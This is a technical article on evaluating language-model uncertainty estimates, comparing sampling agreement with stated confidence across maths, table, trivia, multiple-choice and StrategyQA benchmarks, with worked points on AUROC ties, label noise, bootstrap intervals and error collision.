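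The AUROC formula in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) has no term for ties, so a tie earns nothing rather than half a point. Without the half points, the AUROC for the six invented answers used earlier drops from 0.72 to 0.56, because three of their nine pairs are ties. A finer score with no ties and an AUROC of 0.65 would rank below that result if ties earned half a point, but above it if they earned nothing.

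Merdjanovska and colleagues found an even larger effect in another measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a user rejects more of the least confident ones. A coarse score gives only a few points on this curve, so a program has to fill the gaps between them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold that a user could choose.

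Suppose 80% of answers have an agreement of 1, and 70% of those are right. After rejecting the other 20%, the user can only reject everything, where the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 by convention. A straight line from 0.7 to 1 gives an average accuracy of 0.85 over that stretch, although no threshold achieves it. The stepwise curve stays at 0.7. Over 80% of the axis, the straight line therefore adds 0.12 to the area under the curve.

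That is close to what happened to agreement with Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over four classification sets, with ranks in brackets.

| Score | Linear | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, four runs | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, two best guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Stated confidence, average of four runs | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
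| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement fell from first to last of four on the same data. The AUROC supports the stepwise ranking here. For Qwen3-32B, it was 0.573 for agreement and 0.661 for a single stated confidence. Both tests used labelling tasks and only four runs, so they provide little evidence about agreement on long reasoning problems.

A fair report gives the number of distinct values for each score, counts ties as half in AUROC, and draws any accuracy-rejection curve as steps. A score with few distinct values also gives users few rejection thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

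### Keep the prompt the same

Kim and Kang measured how much the text before an answer can affect a comparison between stated confidence and token probability. They tested five open models on four question sets. For each question, they kept the answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed. They changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability, using either the bare question or the full prompt that had produced the answer.

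| Average over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had a better average AUROC than the token probability in one context and a worse one in the other. The token probability's average ECE barely changed because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. In a typical combination of model and question set, the ECE gap between the two scores changed by 0.287, nearly as much as the gap after the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the score with the lower ECE after the bare question had the higher ECE after the original prompt. The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question, where it was mostly too low, to 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was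 consistently too high.

Kim and Kang didn't test agreement, but the same concern applies to it, because a prompt that changes token probabilities also changes which answers the model samples. If a researcher asks for confidence with one prompt and samples for agreement with another, any difference between the scores may come partly from the prompts. Merdjanovska and colleagues used separate prompts, and the one for agreement didn't ask for a confidence. Taking both scores from the same runs avoids the problem.

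If the model rates its answer in a second pass, the exact wording of the answer matters too. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence on trivia questions was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for an accepted alternative. The second prompt should therefore repeat the answer exactly as the model wrote it.

### Put an interval around the difference

One score may still come out ahead by luck. A bootstrap estimates how much the difference between their AUROCs could vary by chance. It draws n questions at random with replacement from the original n, keeping each question's two scores and label together, then computes both AUROCs on the new set and subtracts one from the other. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval. If the interval includes zero, the test has not settled which score is better.

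Resampling should draw questions rather than individual runs, because ten runs on one question are not ten independent tests. Ding's main data came from 53 people who had run overlapping sets of questions, so Ding resampled by person and, as a check, by question.

The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of cases of the rarer outcome, which is usually the wrong answer. When right answers are plentiful, AUROC is close to an average, over the wrong answers, of the share of right answers that score higher. A model with 92% accuracy makes 40 mistakes on 500 questions. If the shares for those 40 wrong answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.04 and the 95% interval is about ±0.08. Thousands more right answers would hardly narrow the interval, and reducing it to ±0.02 would take about 600 wrong ones. The interval for the difference between the two scores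 can be narrower, because both are evaluated on the same mistakes, but a few dozen mistakes are still rarely enough to show whether a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 is real.

Published comparisons run into this limit. On Ding's 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness and stated confidence had 0.21, but their intervals overlapped widely (0.05 to 0.57 and −0.10 to 0.49). On one of Del and colleagues' three mathematics sets, presumably the 60 AIME problems, five-run agreement scored 0.859 and stated confidence scored 0.788. The standard deviations were 0.079 and 0.068, compared with about 0.01 on the other two sets.

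Combining different kinds of questions gives more mistakes to analyse, but it also changes what the test measures. If a model is good at arithmetic and poor at law, a score that only distinguishes the two subjects will have a high AUROC. *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* reports a similar problem with hard maths questions. Scores based on token probabilities had seemed to reach an AUROC above 0.80, but fell to between 0.60 and 0.75 in a controlled test that compared answers to the same problem. Computing AUROC separately for each type of question and then averaging is therefore safer.

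### Check the answer key

Wrong labels do more damage than you would expect from their number. Suppose a model correctly answers 92% of 1,000 yes/no questions, and 5% of the answers in the key are flipped at random. Each flip causes a right answer to be marked wrong or a wrong answer to be marked right.

| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 874 | 46 | 920 |
| Truly wrong | 4 | 76 | 80 |
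| Total | 878 | 122 | 1,000 |

Only 50 labels have changed, but 46 of the 122 answers marked wrong are really right. Even a flawless confidence score, one that ranks every truly right answer above every truly wrong one, can't rank those 46 below the other right answers except by chance. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the general relation:

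$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

Here α is the share of answers marked right that are actually wrong (4/878, or 0.005), and β is the share of answers marked wrong that are actually right (46/122, or 0.377). If the true AUROC is 1, the measured AUROC is 0.618 + 0.191, or 0.81.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, in which the measured AUROC is the true one times (1 − 2p), plus p, where p is the share of flipped labels. Its prediction of 0.95 for this test is misleading because the formula holds only when right and wrong answers are equally common. The ratio of mislabelled answers to real mistakes grows as the model becomes more accurate. At 98% accuracy with the same 5% of flips, a flawless score would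 have a measured AUROC of only 0.64.

Random flips do not, on average, change which score is better, because they shrink every gap in AUROC by the same factor. In the 92% case, true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 would measure about 0.72 and 0.65, so a gap of 0.10 would shrink to about 0.06 and be harder to tell from chance.

Systematic errors in the answer key can reverse the ranking. If the key is wrong on questions that the model answers correctly on every run, agreement looks badly overconfident, while a more hesitant stated confidence scores better than it should. Grading free-text answers creates similar risks because the grading rule can be biased. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed that choosing a favorable grading rule could raise the share of tests in which one uncertainty method ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 50%. When the grader is another language model, they recommend averaging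 the results over several graders.

For questions with a fixed answer key, the most efficient way to fix grading errors is to recheck every answer marked wrong. In the 92% case, that means rechecking 122 answers and marking 46 of them correct, after which a perfect confidence score would measure above 0.99. The person checking should not see either confidence score. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong that one method scored as high confidence would remove grading errors that count against that method and leave those that count against the other.

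## Which measure wins on which type of question

For models that answer without long reasoning, agreement has usually ranked answers better than stated confidence on questions that require calculation, such as school maths and questions about tables. Stated confidence has had its best results on trivia. Most of these comparisons used more runs to measure agreement than to measure stated confidence, and some applied the two measures to different answers, so it is usually more certain which measure did better than by how much.

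### School maths, dates and law on older models

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 five times on each question with a step-by-step prompt and measured the agreement among its answers. They compared this agreement with the stated confidence from a single run with either the same prompt or the top-K prompt, which asks for several guesses and a probability for each. The table gives the AUROC on four of their test sets.

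| Questions | Agreement, five runs | Stated confidence, step-by-step | Stated confidence, top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | **0.927** | 0.548 | 0.585 |
| Business ethics | **0.790** | 0.560 | 0.733 |
| Dates | 0.668 | 0.574 | **0.742** |
| Professional law | **0.656** | 0.522 | 0.589 |

Agreement had its largest lead on school maths questions, where stated confidence was barely better than guessing. Agreement also did best on law questions, but its AUROC was only 0.656. The top-K prompt did best on date questions, though perhaps only because the mistakes it produces are easier to detect.

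Xiong and colleagues also measured agreement on GPT-4, this time over five runs of the top-K prompt. Agreement scored 0.844 on school maths, compared with 0.810 for stated confidence from one run of the plain prompt. The two scores were 0.662 and 0.609 on law, 0.689 and 0.680 on dates, and 0.563 and 0.680 on business ethics. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but the large gap on school maths had almost disappeared, and stated confidence now scored higher on business ethics.

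Lyu and colleagues covered a wider range of questions, with nine test sets and three OpenAI models (Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). They measured agreement across 40 runs per question, took stated confidence from one extra reply, and averaged the results over five prompt styles. On the seven sets without yes/no questions, agreement had a better Brier score than both forms of stated confidence (phrases and percentages) in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and test set. The table shows five of these sets, and lower scores are better.

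| Questions | GPT-3.5: agreement | phrases | percentages | GPT-4: agreement | phrases | percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | **0.196** | 0.260 | 0.338 | **0.099** | 0.132 | 0.144 |
| Simple sums (ASDiv) | 0.224 | 0.223 | **0.213** | 0.103 | **0.091** | 0.095 |
| Dates | **0.292** | 0.316 | 0.348 | **0.069** | 0.073 | 0.076 |
| Plans for a kitchen robot (SayCan) | **0.126** | 0.267 | 0.341 | **0.065** | 0.279 | 0.481 |
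| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 0.482 | **0.450** | 0.509 | 0.443 | **0.386** | 0.435 |

Agreement worked better on date questions here, so the top-K result on GPT-3.5 doesn't show that stated confidence is generally better for them. On the robot plans, GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.481, far worse than a constant 50% would. Most of its plans were probably right, given how good its agreement score was, so GPT-4 seems to have given low percentages to many correct plans.

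The puzzles about family relations are the clearest exception. In one, Carlos is Clarence's brother, and Carlos's sister Annie asks her mother, Valerie, whether she wants anything from the shops. The model has to work out that Valerie is Clarence's mother. On these puzzles, confidence stated in phrases beats agreement with all three models, while confidence stated as a percentage beats it only with GPT-4. All the scores in the bottom row of the table are worse than 0.25, the score for always giving 50% confidence.

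GPT-4's average of 0.443 shows that agreement failed because many wrong answers came up repeatedly across runs. A right answer given in at least half of the runs adds at most 0.25 to that average. If GPT-4's right answers all met that condition, its wrong answers must have added at least 0.443 each on average, which requires agreement of about two-thirds or more.

### Questions about tables

Newer models show a similar pattern on questions about tables. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tested five methods with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 2,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia. One method measures agreement by giving the model the same table in four file formats, at temperature 0, and counting how many of the four answers match. Another, semantic entropy, measures how evenly the sampled answers are spread over different meanings.

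| Method | Runs | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 69.0% | 0.302 | 0.522 |
| Second-pass self-rating | 2 | 71.6% | 0.281 | 0.568 |
| Agreement across four formats | 4 | 69.6% | 0.169 | 0.737 |
| Agreement across five samples | 5 | 80.4% | 0.096 | 0.752 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 5 | 80.4% | 0.087 | 0.753 |

The five-sample methods were evaluated on a different and more accurate set of answers than stated confidence was, so the gap between 0.752 and 0.522 doesn't come only from the choice of measure. Agreement across formats is a better comparison with stated confidence because its answers were about as accurate (69.6% against 69.0%). Its AUROC was still 0.215 higher, though it used four runs instead of one.

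Voss repeated the test on TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions. Agreement across five samples again had the higher AUROC for each of the three models tested on both sets.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.697 | 0.854 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.747 | 0.828 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.814 |

The result for GPT-4o mini is the most useful of the three, because both methods had almost the same accuracy (26.7% and 27.3%). Voss also ran the sampling three times on this model, and the AUROC varied by only about 0.006 between runs.

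Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception on the Wikipedia tables, where its stated confidence reached 0.812, above the 0.776 for agreement across formats. Stated confidence reached only 0.522 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Gemini (76.2% against 65.5%). GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, which left almost no room to rank its answers, while Gemini's averaged 88.9%. Voss suggests that Gemini's training gave it a different spread of scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason at length before answering, which may have helped.

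### Trivia

Stated confidence won clearly in a small test on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short free-text answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence in one reply. They then ran each model three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the first, so both scores refer to the same answer. Agreement again used more model runs than stated confidence.

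| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement with three more runs | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that all three runs repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | 0.765 | 9 of 99 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | 0.790 | 8 of 99 | 2 |

The repeated errors in the last column account for much of the gap. A wrong answer with full agreement can at best tie with a right one. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors were of this kind, which limits its AUROC to 1 − (4/9)/2, or 0.778. It scored 0.765. Claude's limit is 0.875 by the same calculation, but its score of 0.790 was further below the limit, so some of its right answers must have lacked full agreement.

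These figures are very uncertain because there were so few errors. If one of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers had scored above all the right ones instead of below them, the AUROC of its stated confidence would have dropped by 0.11. The figures also depend on the grading. An automatic comparison with the answer key first marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Claude's wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked all of these by hand, accepted four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's as correct (for example, one model had written "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell"), and dropped one disputed question.

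### Why some errors scatter and others repeat

A likely explanation for these differences is that agreement relies on the hypothesis that faulty lines of reasoning tend to end at different answers, which is much more plausible for calculation slips than for false beliefs. A model that solves a problem in six steps can go wrong at any of them, and each slip leads to a different number. But if a model has learned the wrong name for a boxer, it will probably give that name on every run.

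Error collision puts a number on the difference. It is the chance that two wrong answers sampled for the same question are the same:

$$\text{Error collision} = \sum_{j \neq c} \left( \frac{p_j}{1 - p_c} \right)^2$$

Here c is the right answer, $p_c$ is the chance that a run gives it, and $p_j$ is the chance that a run gives the wrong answer j. Dividing by $1 - p_c$ turns the chances of the wrong answers into shares that add up to 1. We can estimate the collision from actual runs as the fraction of pairs of wrong runs that give the same answer. For example, ten runs on Henry's bike trip gave the right answer, 25 miles, six times, 40 miles three times and 45 miles once. The four wrong runs form six pairs, three of which match, so the estimate is 0.5. Averaging the estimates over many questions gives a figure for a whole test set. The calculation needs the right answers, so it can help to choose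 a measure on test questions but cannot score a new answer.

The collision determines how confident agreement will look when a model has no idea of the right answer. Suppose no run ever ends in the right answer, and write κ for the collision. The share of the most common wrong answer, in the long run, must then satisfy

$$\kappa \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa}$$

When the collision is 0.1, agreement on a wrong answer is between 0.10 and 0.32, which is an obvious warning. At 0.8, agreement is between 0.80 and 0.89, and many users would accept the answer.

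Collision also affects which answer wins the vote. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 40% of its runs. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer wins with an agreement of 0.4. If they all give the same wrong answer, that answer wins with a higher agreement of 0.6, even though the runs are right just as often.

The number of possible answers sets a lower limit on collision. When the answer can be any number, collision can be close to zero. A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong ones, so even random wrong choices match a third of the time. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always match. False beliefs can raise collision far above this limit, as they do on trivia questions, which have countless possible answers.

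### Four options or a thousand

If this explanation is right, agreement should work better on questions with many possible answers than on multiple choice. Ding's data can test this. The 53 people in the study ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question on two hard test sets, GPQA and AIME. GPQA questions have four options, while AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Ding reports rank correlations between agreement and correctness, which depend partly on how often the model is right. They can be converted to AUROC, apart from a small error due to ties, with

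$$\text{AUROC} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where ρ is the correlation and p is the share of questions on which the majority answer is right. The table gives the converted values. Its last two columns, also calculated from Ding's figures, show how often the majority answer on GPQA had an agreement of at least 0.8.

| Model | AUROC, AIME | AUROC, GPQA | Right GPQA answers with agreement ≥ 0.8 | Wrong GPQA answers with agreement ≥ 0.8 |
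|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.82 | 0.62 | 63% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.70 | 76% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step | 0.84 | 0.72 | 73% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 83% | 71% |

Agreement ranked answers better than stated confidence on AIME with every model, by 0.12 to 0.20. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of possible answers may not be the only cause. But Ding found that confident errors on AIME were often spread across different wrong numbers.

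On GPQA, GPT-4.1's answers were almost as consistent across runs when they were wrong as when they were right. As a result, 48% of its answers with an agreement of at least 0.8 were wrong. When a wrong option is chosen in 80% of the runs, the error collision on that question is at least 0.66, twice the value for random wrong choices. Different people's runs often had the same confident errors, and for 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result. Ding warns that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so not all of these results are the model's mistakes.

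Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled them on 48 GPQA questions and again ran each version 50 times. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same option text in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose the letter D too rarely, whichever option was there. A model that favours a letter will answer consistently for a reason unrelated to the question. Researchers can shuffle the options before each run and compare the option texts instead of the letters, so that a preference for a letter lowers the agreement instead of raising it.

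Ding's test of stated confidence was too small to show much about how it compares. Wang and Zhang tested their 24 methods on both open and multiple-choice questions, with 500 questions per test set and five samples wherever a method needed them. On the three open sets, which included TriviaQA, the methods that generally did well included averaging stated confidence over several runs and combining different signals. On multiple choice, methods that use the listed options had the clearest advantage. One of these asks the model to argue for each option in turn, then uses a top-K prompt.

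That advice fits the explanation, because a prompt can make the model consider wrong options that are known in advance, whereas the model may never consider them in repeated runs. But the evidence for the advice is narrow. The only multiple-choice set was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw false answers from models, so the effect of answer format can't be separated from the effect of the kind of error. The 24 methods also didn't include plain agreement, though they did include semantic entropy, which is closely related.

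### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors separately. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer a repeated error if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Their questions came from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ.

They then tested how well several methods could tell right answers from each kind of error. The ranges below cover four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both test sets. For the self-check, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true, and read the probability of the reply "true" from the model's token probabilities.

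| Method | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (sampling) | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Self-check | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC on repeated errors fell below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations of model and test set. This follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors, all of which have full agreement, so it isn't good evidence that sampling is actively misleading. If 90% of right answers also have full agreement, they tie with the errors and the other 10% rank as less certain, which gives an AUROC of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

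The self-check result is more informative because the selection didn't guarantee it. The self-check beat semantic entropy in seven of the eight combinations on repeated errors, but lost in all eight on the other errors. Asking a model about its answer can therefore detect some errors that sampling can't. Tan and colleagues didn't test plain agreement or a stated percentage, so the table covers only two closely related measures.

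These figures also allow an estimate of when asking becomes the better choice. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if a share r of all errors are repeated errors,

$$\text{AUROC} = r \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{repeated}} + (1 - r) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.52 on repeated errors and 0.92 on other errors, while the self-check scored 0.68 and 0.80. The two methods would therefore tie if 43% of errors were repeated, assuming that both tests used similar correct answers. The break-even point was between 15% and 42% in six other combinations of model and dataset, and in the last one semantic entropy scored higher at any share of repeated errors. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, 44% of DeepSeek's errors and 25% of Claude's recurred in all three extra runs. Asking the model for its confidence should work better at or near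 those shares, and it did, although three extra runs are a much looser test of repetition than 15.

The share of repeated errors may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Agreement therefore misses a larger share of their mistakes on factual questions.

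A second model can catch some repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. The overlap can be much larger on multiple-choice questions. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as chance would predict. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, but agreement between models is weaker evidence when there are few options to choose from.

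### Results that do not fit

On ASDiv, agreement had a worse Brier score than stated confidence with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though it should do well on simple sums. One problem asks how many apples are in a basket with seven red and two green ones, and false beliefs are unlikely to cause errors on a question like that. Mistakes in the answer key can't fully explain the result either, because agreement had a Brier score of 0.090 with Codex on the same problems.

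The scale that converts phrases to probabilities may explain GPT-4's result. The strongest phrase, "almost certain", counts as 95%, while agreement can reach 100%. If GPT-4 got 10% of the problems wrong and its runs always agreed, agreement would have a Brier score of 0.100. With the same error rate, answering "almost certain" every time would score 0.093, even though giving every answer the same confidence is useless for ranking them. GPT-4's actual scores were 0.103 for agreement and 0.091 for stated confidence.

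The same effect could account for much of the loss on family relations, where errors were more common and each overconfident one was penalised more. Lyu and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on the scale, choosing the best threshold for each score on 100 questions, then using it to separate right from wrong answers on the rest. On school maths, agreement did more than twice as well as stated confidence. On family relations, agreement was still ahead with GPT-4, while all the scores performed similarly with GPT-3.5. So the Brier scores on these puzzles don't show that stated confidence ranks the answers better.

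The business ethics results are harder to explain. These are multiple-choice questions about knowledge and judgement, so errors should repeat and agreement should do poorly. But agreement scored 0.790 on GPT-3.5, its second-best result in Xiong and colleagues' table, and only 0.563 on GPT-4. The drop may be because repeated errors are more common in the stronger model, as Tan and colleagues' counts would suggest, but the two tests also used different prompts.

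In Ding's small comparison on GPQA, agreement had a higher rank correlation with correctness than stated confidence did, though not by a reliable margin. This is surprising because nearly half of GPT-4.1 mini's wrong majority answers on GPQA had an agreement of at least 0.8, which should give stated confidence a chance to do better.

Error collision predicts only how well agreement will work, but the ranking also depends on how well stated confidence works. On law questions, agreement did as poorly on GPT-3.5 as error collision predicts, but it still beat stated confidence because stated confidence was close to guessing. On Voss's Wikipedia tables, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 across five models answering the same kind of question, so the difference must come from the models.

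## Yes/no questions: why StrategyQA is hard for both measures

Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so agreement should do poorly on such questions, and stated confidence could do better. On StrategyQA, stated confidence mostly has not done better. The published AUROCs for either score used alone range from 0.49 to 0.69.

### Questions with hidden steps

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, which was built to test whether a model can work out for itself which facts a question depends on. To answer the title question, for example, a model has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date of the laptop's invention, and the question mentions neither. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" depends on the same facts but makes the comparison explicit.

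Crowd workers wrote the questions. Each worker received the title and a short description of a popular Wikipedia page, along with the answer (yes or no) that the question had to have. Workers more often received whichever answer was rarer so far. The answer was yes for 46.8% of the 2,290 training questions and 46.1% of the 490 test questions.

Geva and colleagues then tested each new question on two groups of small language models. They rejected a question if at least four of the five models in the first group, which stayed fixed, answered it correctly, or if all three models in the second group did. They kept retraining the second group on the questions collected so far, so that it would learn recurring patterns. The filter removed 3,305 questions, more than the 2,780 that remain.

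Other workers split each question into about three steps on average. For example, they split "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" into questions about where penguins live, what conditions they need, and whether Miami has those conditions.

The researchers answered 100 StrategyQA questions themselves, with access to Wikipedia, and got 87% right. They made most of their mistakes because they couldn't find the evidence, but 3% of the questions were ambiguous enough to allow the opposite answer. The best model they tested got about 66% right, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.9%.

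The answer key has some problems. Geva and colleagues removed 55 questions whose answers workers had flagged as wrong. Experts then checked 100 of the remaining answers; they agreed with 94, disagreed with 2, and found no clear answer for 4. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of debatable questions. One is whether a person with celiac disease should avoid spaghetti. The key says yes, but GPT-3 answered no and added that it depends on the ingredients. Another is whether the musician Post Malone has a fear of needles. GPT-3 gave the expected "no", based on his many tattoos, but noted that the evidence was insufficient.

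Wrong labels are too rare to explain the low AUROCs. If 4% of the labels were wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time and has a true AUROC of 0.65 would still have a measured AUROC of about 0.63.

### What the comparisons found

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on Meta's Llama 3 70B in 2025. Agreement is measured across five runs, while stated confidence comes from a single run.

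| Score | GPT-3.5: AUROC | ECE | Llama 3: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, same prompt repeated | 0.608 | 0.233 | 0.601 | 0.173 |
| Agreement, misleading hints added | **0.615** | 0.218 | **0.653** | **0.117** |
| Stated confidence, step-by-step | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.646 | 0.118 |
| Stated confidence, top-K | 0.613 | **0.140** | 0.550 | 0.211 |

On GPT-3.5, the four AUROCs are within 0.017 of each other, too close to show which measure is better. When Zhou and colleagues reran the step-by-step prompt on GPT-3.5, they got 0.564 instead of the 0.598 that Xiong and colleagues had reported, so repeating the test changed the result by more than the choice of measure did.

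On Llama 3, a single stated confidence ranked answers better than five repeated runs (0.646 against 0.601). The hints, which suggest a random answer to the model, did slightly better still, although on school maths with GPT-3.5 they did worse than plain repetition (0.886 against 0.927). A possible reason for the difference is that repeated runs of a yes/no question often all give the same answer, whereas a hint tests how easily the model changes it. Top-K did badly on Llama 3, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues asked for five guesses on questions with only two answers. Their combined score was the highest in the table, at 0.745.

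With the plain prompt, stated confidence on StrategyQA was close to guessing for all five models that Xiong and colleagues tested, ranging from 0.493 for GPT-3 to 0.560 for Llama 2. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 0.553 with that prompt, while its agreement over five runs of the top-K prompt scored 0.654. Zhou and colleagues later got 0.688 from GPT-4's stated confidence by having it reason step by step. That is the highest published figure for a single score on StrategyQA, though it comes from a different study than the 0.654.

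Lyu and colleagues measured Brier scores (lower is better):

| Model | Agreement | First minus second | Phrases | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | **0.213** | 0.256 | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.411 | 0.376 | **0.329** | 0.342 |
| GPT-4 | 0.205 | 0.207 | **0.195** | 0.220 |

Agreement clearly does best on Codex. Confidence stated in phrases does best on GPT-3.5 and, narrowly, on GPT-4, but all four of GPT-3.5's scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would score.

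### How two answers weaken agreement

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in a share p of its runs. If the question is yes/no, all the other runs give the same wrong answer. With enough runs, therefore,

$$\text{agreement} = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

A yes/no question the model gets right 90% of the time and one it gets right 10% of the time both have an agreement of 0.9, so we can't tell them apart from the votes.

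Agreement also can't fall below 0.5, and with few runs it stays well above that even when the model is guessing. The table shows the three possible splits of five runs, the score for each, and how often guessing produces it.

| Split | Agreement | First minus second | Entropy-based | Frequency under guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 6% |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 31% |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 63% |

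The average agreement of a guessing model is 0.69. It drops to 0.56 with 40 runs, so more runs help to detect guessing.

More runs don't help when the model leans towards the wrong answer. How much should a user trust five identical answers? The odds that they are right rather than wrong are

$$\frac{P(\text{all } K \text{ right})}{P(\text{all } K \text{ the same wrong answer})} = \frac{p^K}{\sum_j q_j^K}$$

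where $q_j$ is the chance that a run gives the wrong answer j. Take a question that the model gets right in 40% of its runs. If it is a yes/no question, the single wrong answer has a chance of 60%, and five identical answers are 7.6 times likelier to be wrong than right. If the errors are instead spread evenly over six wrong answers, each has a chance of 10%, and five identical answers are 171 times likelier to be right. On the yes/no question, ten identical answers would be 58 times likelier to be wrong.

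*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows how much less accurate a majority vote can be when wrong answers agree. If 8 of 20 stored answers are right, a vote among nine drawn at random is right 97.8% of the time when the wrong answers all differ, but only 20.5% of the time when they are all the same.

Agreement can still rank yes/no answers better than chance, but only if the model is more consistent on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 60 right in 90% of its runs, gets 20 right in 10% of its runs, and guesses on the other 20. Its majority answer is right on about 70 questions. The AUROC of agreement is 0.57 with five runs and would reach only 0.60 with unlimited runs. These hypothetical results are close to GPT-3.5's measured ones, an accuracy of 68.4% in Zhou and colleagues' test and an AUROC of 0.608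 in Xiong and colleagues' test.

If the success rate on every question stays the same but the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, then with enough runs the most common answer is right on 80 questions, with agreement of at least 0.5. It is wrong on the other 20, with agreement of at most 0.15. Agreement therefore ranks every right answer above every wrong one, for an AUROC of 1.

### Disagreement that the final answer conceals

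The steps behind a StrategyQA question are usually open-ended, so a model's wrong answers to them could differ from run to run. For example, one question asks whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery. Geva and colleagues break it into steps that ask for the type of battery, its material, the melting point of that material and whether a microwave gets that hot. Three runs could give three different melting points and still all answer "no". The different melting points would reveal the model's uncertainty, but an agreement score based on the final answers would be 1.

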